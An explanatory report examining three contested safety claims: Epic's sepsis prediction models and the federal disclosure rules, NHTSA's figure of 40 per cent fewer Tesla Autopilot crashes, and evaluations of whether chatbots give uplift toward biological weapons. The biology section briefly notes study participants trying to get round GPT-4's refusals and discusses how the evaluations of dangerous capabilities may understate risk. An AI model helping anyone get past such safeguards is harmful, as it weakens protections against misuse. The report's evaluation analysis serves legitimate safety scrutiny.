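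Two things probably made the first model look better in Epic's tests than on the wards. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it used antibiotics as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model that reacts to the order will score well but give the doctor little new information. Epic had also checked the model against labels that were not based on patients' clinical condition. A model can accurately predict which patients will have sepsis in their billing records but be worse at identifying who is about to become ill.

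### Epic's second model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It used a different statistical method and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals could adjust it to their own past patients. These changes closely match the published criticisms, and the 2021 study likely influenced them, though Epic had commercial reasons to improve a weak product anyway.

Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, from three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2026 on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, after each had adjusted the model to its own patients. Several of the researchers worked at these health systems, which were Epic customers. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the test.

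| Epic's second model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| High scores to check per sepsis case in the next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test (%) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

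This time the outside test broadly confirmed the developer's figures, and at two sites the model performed better than Epic had reported. The new model outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The table also shows that an AUC is a poor guide to how the alarm will perform on a ward. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of flagged patients had sepsis in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds differed so much that a hospital that copied another's could get far too many alarms or far too few.

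The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold repeatedly. At Michigan, staff who responded to every high score would check 69 of them for each one that came in the four hours before sepsis (fourth row). The researchers suggest silencing repeat alarms for the same patient for a period such as eight hours.

The last row matters because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The researchers followed this advice and left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30.1 per cent of the cases at Michigan. The alarm caught 60 per cent of the rest, or about 42 per cent of all cases. The omission may do little harm if doctors recognise most of these patients on arrival, but hospitals should not read the 60 per cent as a share of all sepsis patients.

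The new model's early warnings are a better argument for it than its AUC. In the cases it caught, its warning typically came before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the usual signs that they suspect sepsis. The median lead was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the earlier warnings changed treatment or saved anyone, and they advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

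By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and about three years after Epic released a better version. Ninety-five organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version.

### Federal rules, and the rollback of 2026

Two federal rules later addressed the problems these studies exposed. One required software developers to disclose more, and the other made hospitals responsible for discrimination caused by the tools they use.

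The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. Developers take its requirements seriously because hospitals and clinics that treat Medicare patients can lose money if they don't use certified products. In December 2023, ONC finalised HTI-1, a rule that covers predictive tools in certified software. Healthcare Dive reported that developers would have to let users see a tool's known risks and inappropriate uses. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers had to make 31 such items available from January 2025. These included who had paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it had learned from, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

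Such a label would have helped more with Optum's score than with Epic's alarm. A hospital that read "predicts cost" on a tool for finding sick patients might have asked whether cost was a good measure of sickness. Epic had already given its customers an AUC. If a label had repeated that number, Michigan still would not have known that the model would do much worse there.

The second rule came from ONC's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022) proposed new regulations under it. The final version, in the Federal Register (2024), includes a section on "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers software and paper tools such as triage flowcharts, according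 to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Hospitals and others under the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use such tools. A biased cost score could put a hospital in breach even if the hospital had no part in designing it, so the rule gives buyers a reason to question developers.

HHS proposed the anti-discrimination rule, and ONC the disclosure rule, after both studies had appeared, so the studies may have influenced the rules. But there were other pressures. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* describes the provision on algorithms as part of the department's response to a presidential order on AI. The link between the studies and the letters from New York and the two senators is firmer, because the letters cited the Optum findings directly.

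The anti-discrimination rule still requires hospitals to look for racial bias in clinical tools, although a federal court in Mississippi struck down other parts of it in October 2025. Those parts had extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, as LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains. In a June 2026 notice, HHS (2026) said that it would not enforce them but that the rest of the rule remained in force.

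In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and all the disclosure requirements for predictive tools. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*, ONC argued that the disclosures had no demonstrated clinical usefulness and did not fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first argument has some force, because a long label doesn't help people who don't read it. But the requirements had been in effect for less than a year, which is too short a time to show whether they worked.

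ONC received more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the existing requirements for predictive tools. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet the tools themselves.

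ONC's final rule, published in October 2026, removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34 and keeps those on privacy and security. But it still abolishes all the disclosure items for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks from 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC argues in the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more time for what hospitals need and that more competition will give buyers more choice.

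Having a choice of models helps hospitals that can tell a good one from a bad one. A large university hospital can run its own test, as Michigan did, but a small hospital may lack both the analysts and enough sepsis cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. It will still have to check its tools for discrimination, but federal certification will no longer require developers to tell it what data the tools were trained on. It can ask for this information in its contract, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check for remaining duties under their contracts, anti-discrimination law and any Food and Drug Administration requirements. ONC has said that it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

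## Tesla Autopilot: the claim of 40 per cent fewer crashes

The best-known safety claim about Tesla's Autopilot was that crashes fell by about 40 per cent after cars received the steering function. The claim carried unusual weight because it came from a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Only Tesla and the US government had the data behind it. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, sued for the data and showed in 2019 that the figure depended on leaving out miles that the cars had driven.

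Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps the car at a distance from the one ahead. The driver has to watch the road the whole time.

### How the figure arose and how Tesla used it

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked. NHTSA opened an investigation in June and obtained data from Tesla on 43,781 cars. Tesla was already saying that the data were "unequivocal" and that Autopilot with an attentive driver was safer than manual driving.

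NHTSA closed the investigation on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect. Its *ODI Resume* (2017) has one paragraph and a chart on crash rates. The agency divided the number of crashes in which an airbag inflated by the miles driven. The rate was 1.3 per million miles before the cars had Autosteer and 0.8 afterwards, a fall of "almost 40 percent". According to the footnotes, only about a third of the cars had driven any distance before installation, and the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. NHTSA gave no totals for crashes or miles and no confidence interval.

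Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the finding the same day. In March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Model X hit a highway barrier in California with Autopilot engaged. Tesla cited the figure in a blog post four days later, according to a timeline in Fortune (2018). In another post, which Electrek reprinted, the company wrote that the US government had found that the first version of Autopilot cut crash rates "by as much as 40%".

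Tesla's claim was stronger than NHTSA's. The agency had reported a fall in airbag crashes after installation, which might have had several causes. Tesla credited Autopilot with the fall and did not mention that the figure covered only airbag crashes.

### Doubts before the data came out

In *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, Smith (2018), a law professor who studies automated driving, showed without seeing the data that the figure was implausible. If drivers used Autopilot for half their miles, he wrote, the crash rate with Autopilot on would have to fall by 80 per cent for the overall rate to fall by 40 per cent. But about 20 per cent of the crash-involved vehicles in Pennsylvania's records had been hit from behind, which Autopilot could rarely prevent. Autopilot would therefore have had to prevent nearly all other crashes.

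Smith also pointed out that Tesla had added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings about six months before Autosteer. These features work with Autopilot off, so they might account for some of the improvement.

On 2 May 2018, NHTSA distanced itself from Tesla's use of the figure, calling its own calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have been a reason to investigate further.

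It is sensible for an investigator to check quickly for warning signs, but finding no increase in crashes doesn't establish that the technology prevents them. The missing mileage also made the earlier crash rate look higher than it was, which could have hidden the increase NHTSA was looking for.

### The lawsuit

Quality Control Systems had asked for the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its president, Randy Whitfield, wanted to know whether anyone could reproduce the result. He complained that NHTSA had not published even "the numerators and the denominators" of its crash rates, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2017).

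NHTSA promised an answer by mid-April but did not send one. The firm sued in June, and in July the agency refused the request, saying that disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a judge issued an opinion against NHTSA, the government released the data on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request.

Whitfield's firm reported that it had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors and that nobody had paid for the lawsuit or the analysis. It had criticised NHTSA before, so it was not a neutral party. But it matters more that other people could use the released spreadsheet to check its work.

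### How missing miles inflate a crash rate

Suppose a group of cars drives 10 million miles before installation and 10 million after, with 10 airbag crashes in each period. The rate is one crash per million miles both times, so the software has made no difference.

Now suppose the records omit 4 million of the earlier miles but include all the crashes. The earlier rate becomes 10 crashes in 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The later rate is still 1 per million, so the crash rate seems to have fallen by 40 per cent. If only earlier miles are missing, the false improvement always equals the share of earlier miles left out.

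NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) grouped the cars by which readings were available and reconstructed what NHTSA had counted.

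| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading before and after | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
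| All cars, including 135 with other gaps in their records | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

Dividing total crashes by total miles reproduces NHTSA's result. The rate falls by 39 per cent, from 1.33 crashes per million miles (86 in 64.8 million) to 0.81 (192 in 235.9 million).

But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes happened in cars for which NHTSA had counted no earlier miles. For 14,260 of these cars, it had a mileage reading from after installation but none from before, and it counted their earlier miles as zero. It apparently assumed that the 14,791 cars with neither reading had come with Autosteer. That may have been true of most of them, but three had an airbag crash on record from before installation.

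Without the cars in those two rows, the rate falls by 11 per cent, from 1.05 to 0.94 crashes per million miles. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Even this smaller fall is probably exaggerated, because it includes the 8,881 cars with a gap between their readings. NHTSA left out all of the miles these cars drove within the gaps, about 59 million, which is 2.6 times the distance it counted for them before installation.

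Nobody can tell from the data how many of the 59 million miles were driven before installation. The crash rate for those cars rose by about 60 per cent if all of them were, and fell by about 77 per cent if none were. The firm found that the gaps were concentrated among cars with few recorded miles before installation, so leaving out the missing miles inflated the earlier rate more than the later one.

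If airbag crashes are treated as independent events, the 95 per cent confidence interval around NHTSA's result runs from a fall of about 21 per cent to one of about 52 per cent. NHTSA had enough crashes to rule out chance, but a confidence interval would not have shown that it had divided them by the wrong number of miles.

### Did Autosteer increase crashes?

Whitfield's firm inferred that Tesla had recorded the exact mileage at which Autosteer was installed in the 5,714 cars whose two mileage readings matched. These cars had 0.76 crashes with airbag deployment per million miles before installation and 1.21 after, an increase of 59 per cent.

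This result is much weaker than the criticism of NHTSA's method. The subset was only 13 per cent of the cars and was not a random sample. It included only cars that had been on the road before Autosteer arrived and had unusually complete records. There were only 96 crashes in all, so the 95 per cent interval for the change is wide, from an increase of about 4 per cent to an increase of about 140 per cent.

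The firm also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each car's mileage. In this model, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after installation, with an interval of 1.57 to 3.8. But the model also implied that cars were less likely to crash the further they drove. This may be because a crash takes a car off the road for repairs, which reduces its mileage, or because the data were wrong. The firm warned that it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

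Tesla's data also left out crashes that wrecked cars before they could receive Autopilot. This makes the earlier crash rate look too low and Autosteer look worse. However, Tesla introduced other safety features before Autosteer, and cars drove some of the earlier miles without them, which makes Autosteer look better. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

NHTSA could have compared these cars with Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, but it had asked Tesla only about cars with the system. Insurance records offered some independent evidence. As Quality Control Systems Corp. noted, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13 per cent fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled but no significant difference in other claims, including those for injuries.

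The reanalysis therefore showed that NHTSA's data did not support a 40 per cent fall. It did not show that Autosteer caused more crashes.

### The replies

Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds* carried Tesla's full statement, which objected that the analysis "dismissed the data from all but 5,714 vehicles". That is a fair objection to the finding of a 59 per cent increase, but it doesn't answer the criticism of NHTSA's figure, because the firm had also examined the other cars and found miles missing from their records.

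Tesla also said that the analysis covered only about 0.5 per cent of the miles its cars had driven by 2019. Data from more recent driving could show that later versions of Autopilot were safe, but could not correct a calculation about cars from 2014 to 2016.

The company pointed instead to its own figures for the last quarter of 2018, which put the rate at one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.6 million with it off, according to Claims Journal (2019). Unlike NHTSA's comparison, this one separated driving with Autopilot from driving without it. But Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and other limited-access roads, which generally have fewer crashes per mile, so the type of road probably explains some of the difference.

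NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the analysis "with interest" and would comment "as appropriate". Smith told Claims Journal that an overworked agency had done a rough calculation that "probably took on greater significance than anyone intended". That plausibly explains the original mistake, but not why NHTSA then spent more than a year resisting the release of the data.

The lawsuit forced the government to release the data, but the reanalysis had no visible effect on what NHTSA said about the figure. The agency had already backed away from the figure nine months before the reanalysis, after Huang's death and Tesla's renewed use of the claim. The pending lawsuit may have contributed to that decision, but the reanalysis could not have, because the firm did not yet have the data. NHTSA still has the 2017 report on its website, with the original sentence in it.

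### The crash-reporting order of 2021

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered car makers to report serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, as well as crashes of self-driving vehicles. Until then, the agency had limited information on such crashes, and it varied between manufacturers, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

Under the current version, a company must report certain crashes if the assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. These are crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver took over just before impact. Senator Markey's office criticised Tesla's own safety statistics for using a different window. It also warned that a severe crash can destroy the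 equipment a car uses to report the crash.

The order made it harder for companies to keep crashes secret, but it did not solve the problem Whitfield had found, because companies do not have to report how many miles their cars have driven. Without the mileage, the public cannot use the reports to calculate a crash rate. The public also cannot fairly compare companies by their number of crashes, because a company whose cars send data automatically will learn of crashes that another company misses.

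The reanalysis could have influenced the order, since both concerned the lack of reliable crash data. But if the reanalysis had been a major influence, NHTSA would probably have asked for mileage.

In 2025, there were rumours that the new US administration would repeal the order. NHTSA kept it but eased some of the duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. For example, companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and they have five days to report the most severe crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect that June and runs for three years from its issue in April. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

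### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA opened another defect investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. It expanded the investigation in 2022. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The company did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it agreed to send the cars a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers.

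The recall concerned how well Autopilot kept drivers attentive. NHTSA noted in its account of the investigation that Tesla itself classed Autopilot as a system needing the driver's direct supervision. In 2017, the agency had concluded that Tesla's precautions against misuse were adequate. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates accidents, disagreed that year. Its chairman said that "system safeguards were lacking" in the Florida crash and that Autopilot gave the driver too much freedom to look away.

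The later crashes were the main cause of the recall. The Safety Board's criticism is a *possible* influence, because the Board had identified the same weakness six years earlier. The reanalysis of the 40 per cent figure had *no visible effect*. It removed a reason to believe that Autopilot had already proved safe, but it contained no evidence about drivers' attention.

In April 2024, after further crashes in cars with the update, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked. In May it sent Tesla an 18-page letter asking how the company had used the science of human behaviour in designing Autopilot. It also asked which employees evaluated drivers' behaviour, what their qualifications were and whether their jobs still existed (Fortune, 2024). Tesla was laying off about a tenth of its staff at the time.

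### Access to the data in 2025 and 2026

A request like Whitfield's might well fail today. In June 2019, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency can withhold a company's confidential information without having to show "substantial competitive harm", the ground NHTSA had used. In a later lawsuit over Tesla's records, the judge noted that Tesla customarily kept the information private and that NHTSA had promised to keep it private too. The plaintiff disputed neither point, according to the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025).

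The crash-reporting order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three kinds of information confidential: the version of the system, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. The Washington Post sued for these records on Tesla's cars. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed NHTSA to withhold the versions and descriptions because disclosing them would harm Tesla competitively, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). But the judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown such harm from disclosing whether the cars were in those conditions. Those records could help outsiders see how often drivers crash while using Autopilot on roads Tesla did not design it for.

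## Chatbots and biological weapons: disputed tests, 2024 to 2026

Quality Control Systems had to sue before it could check the arithmetic behind the claim about Autopilot. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was more open when it tested whether its GPT-4 model could help someone make a biological weapon. It published the experiment's design, its results and some of the raw data, and critics disputed what the results meant.

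Researchers cannot measure this danger directly, because that would mean asking people to make a weapon. They instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. They use substitute tasks, such as writing plans, answering exam questions and doing harmless laboratory work. A developer that uses such a task to argue that a model is safe also has to show that the task would have revealed a danger if there were one.

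### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The experiment in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 participants, of whom 50 were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

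Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it, and the difference between the two student groups was 0.25 points. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

The students' result is hard to interpret. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get round its refusals. Their gain of 0.25 therefore reflects the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

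Strict marking may have hidden some of the effect in both groups. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the answer. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early error could score about the same as someone who knew almost nothing.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. This rule is meant for a single comparison. OpenAI used five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard people found the task) on five tasks in two groups. OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran, but testing every combination would take 50. If GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of the 50 would probably be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the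 chance of at least one such result would be about 92 per cent.

OpenAI dealt with this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a difference counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The risk of one or more false alarms in the whole study is then at most 5 per cent.

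But the correction also makes real effects much easier to miss. Suppose GPT-4 truly raises experts' scores on one task by 1 point, and the scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 2 points. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test needs a measured gain of about 0.95 points and will detect the effect about 54 per cent of the time. The corrected test needs a gain of about 1.85 points and will detect it about 8 per cent of the time, which makes it of little use as the tripwire OpenAI wanted its experiment to be.

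Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, centred his criticism on this correction. He wrote that it is meant for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tests many relationships without a clear idea of what to expect. Marcus argued that OpenAI had one obvious question, whether people with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, and should have combined the accuracy scores and made a single comparison. OpenAI had already acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would be statistically significant if it assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

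### Was the objection right?

There is a reasonable case for correcting for multiple comparisons, because OpenAI listed five measures and did not report having chosen total accuracy as the main one beforehand. Researchers who can pick whichever of five measures is statistically significant will raise too many false alarms. So will a critic who picks a measure after reading the results, even if the choice looks sensible. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and make it easier for an improvement to count as significant.

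OpenAI could have used a milder correction by comparing only total accuracy and total completeness, for experts and for students. That would have meant four tests and a significance threshold of 1.25 per cent. The footnote does not give the exact result for total accuracy, so readers can't tell whether it would have met that threshold. Walsh went too far in writing that the results would have been significant without the correction OpenAI used, since OpenAI had conceded this only for total accuracy.

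Marcus was still right about the main point. Correcting for 50 comparisons suits a claim that GPT-4 helps with one particular stage of the work, but it is a poor way to find out whether GPT-4 helps at all. The correction was also stricter than necessary, because the same people did all five tasks and those who gave accurate answers probably tended to give complete ones. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to prefer a more sensitive test.

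The words "at most" are also a problem, because a study that finds no significant difference has not shown that the difference is small. To show that it was, OpenAI needed the upper end of a confidence interval and some idea of how large an increase would be dangerous. If its footnote refers to the experts, a rough calculation puts the upper end at no more than about 1.9 points, or twice the measured gain. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know what increase would matter, so it had no standard for calling the result mild.

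Some of Marcus's other arguments were weaker. On each of the five tasks, the experts with GPT-4 were more likely to reach a high score, and he compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the tasks were not independent, because the same people did all five, and a GPT-4 group that happened to include better biologists would tend to do better on all of them. He also noted that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, against one of the 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17 per cent of the time, and this was the most striking of several results.

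The study therefore gave some evidence that GPT-4 helped experts write better plans, but it did not test whether anyone could carry them out. OpenAI has not changed its conclusion since the criticism.

### The tests of o1-preview

By September 2024, the dispute had shifted from whether models could help experts to whether they could help novices. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* rated the biological risk of its new model, o1-preview, as "Medium" because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. A "High" rating would have meant that it could enable someone with only basic training to create one. OpenAI's safety framework at the time allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower.

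OpenAI ruled out the higher rating, arguing that making a biological weapon "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It was planning tests in a real laboratory with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview without any results from those tests. In the meantime, it used three multiple-choice tests as an early indicator.

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti (2024) examined OpenAI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, using only what OpenAI and the tests' creators had published. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had paid for the development of two of the tests, but wrote in a personal capacity. He reasoned that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it.

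One test was ProtocolQA, which involves correcting laboratory instructions. A near-final version of o1-preview had come close to human experts on it. The version that OpenAI released scored 81 per cent, slightly above the experts' 79 or so, a figure that OpenAI left out.

Another test covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at work and rarely write down. Versions of o1-preview scored 67 to 69 per cent, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison, so nobody outside the company could tell whether this was good or bad.

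On the remaining test, Cloning Scenarios, which asks about the results of complicated DNA experiments, the model scored 36 to 39 per cent, against about 60 for experts. Four of the five results OpenAI published for different models were exactly 39.4 per cent, which Righetti found suspicious. But OpenAI had used only 33 questions, so 39.4 per cent is 13 right answers, and ties are likely on such a short test. The confidence interval around that score runs from about 25 to 56 per cent, which is below the experts' score. His better objection was that the test was designed for professional research, so a model might fail it and still be able to coach a beginner through something simpler.

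A model's score when tested alone may also understate what a person can do with its help. Righetti cited an earlier OpenAI test in which novices scored 20 to 30 per cent with the internet and 50 to 70 per cent with help from another model, GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored close to zero on what seems to have been the same test, though OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking.

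Righetti wrote that he could not tell whether o1-preview deserved a High rating, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. In the comments, a reader who had created a similar test, BioLP-Bench, raised a deeper doubt. GPT-4o had scored 53 per cent on ProtocolQA and one of Anthropic's models had scored 48 per cent, but on BioLP-Bench they had scored 17 and 7 per cent. If two tests of the same skill show such different gaps between the same two models, researchers may not know what either test measures.

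### What OpenAI changed in December 2024

OpenAI's next report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), covered the full version of o1 and filled some of the gaps. It added the missing expert scores on tacit knowledge. OpenAI also replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with one that required written answers, and recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to take it. The report also added BioLP-Bench and a set of virology questions from SecureBio. The table combines the results from the two reports.

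| Test | o1-preview or o1 (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 81 | about 79 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | below 42 | 42 (median), 57 (consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 67 to 69 | 57 (median), 80 (consensus) |
| Cloning Scenarios | 36 to 39 | about 60 |
| BioLP-Bench | 33 to 36 | 38 |

The new figures helped both sides. The models fell below the experts when they had to write their own answers, as OpenAI's claim would predict. On tacit knowledge, however, they had beaten the median expert all along, and readers of the September report had no way of knowing it. (OpenAI's September scores used the answer that the model gave most often in 32 attempts, so comparing them with a single expert flatters the model somewhat.)

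OpenAI kept the Medium rating and repeated its sentence about hands-on skills almost word for word. Righetti had no visible effect on the rating, but he may have influenced the tests. The new expert scores closely match what he had asked for two months earlier, though OpenAI did not mention him when it described the biological tests, and the work may already have been under way before he asked.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

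SecureBio then tried to measure how well AI models could advise on experiments that go wrong, the kind of help Righetti had said a novice would need. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which began with more than 500 questions that 68 virologists contributed from their own laboratory work. Other virologists reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. This left 322 questions, 221 of which included a picture.

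The virologists who took the test answered only questions in their own specialties and averaged 22.1 per cent. They had access to the internet, according to the announcement *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test (confidence interval roughly 38 to 49). It beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. It came out in February 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI published its study of GPT-4, but nobody measured its performance against virologists for more than a year.

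The marking explains much of why specialists got nearly four in five questions wrong in their own field. Each question came with several statements, and a virologist or model had to identify all the correct ones to score. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74 per cent of the time, they will get the whole question right only about 22 per cent of the time. A model that judges each correctly about 85 per cent of the time will score about 44 per cent, so a modest advantage on each statement doubles the score.

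SecureBio's explanation was that each answer reflected a consensus among a few virologists. Individual virologists often disagreed with that consensus, whereas the models had learned from the writings of the whole field. SecureBio also found that on some questions several models agreed with each other but not with the official answer, so a few of the official answers may be wrong.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. On the text-only virology questions, the best score more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025, and o3 again scored about twice as high as the experts.

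These results weakened one part of OpenAI's argument. Laboratory skill includes knowing what to do when an experiment fails, and by 2025 the models gave better written advice on this than most virologists did. The test did not show that a beginner could describe the problem well enough to get that advice, or had the manual skill to follow it. SecureBio accepted that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argued that tutorials and the models themselves could teach a beginner enough to ask them.

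### A standard for reporting the tests

The format of the questions also affected results on the virology test. In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used an early version of SecureBio's questions in which the model had to pick one answer. Its models o1 and o3 both scored 59 per cent, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio required all the correct answers, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44, a real improvement that OpenAI's report did not show. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it only after the o3 report came out.

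Righetti and others had by then turned such complaints into STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under it, developers should report the number of questions, an example question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on, the scores of human experts and a measure of uncertainty. They should also explain which results would change their conclusion.

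Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three of the industry's most detailed reports, published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for its written version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for another test. Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19 for any test. None of the companies gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion about the model's capabilities would be wrong.

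Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology questions, so that comparison was unfair to them. The company had reported its own numbers correctly, but readers could not tell from them that the model had caught up with specialists.

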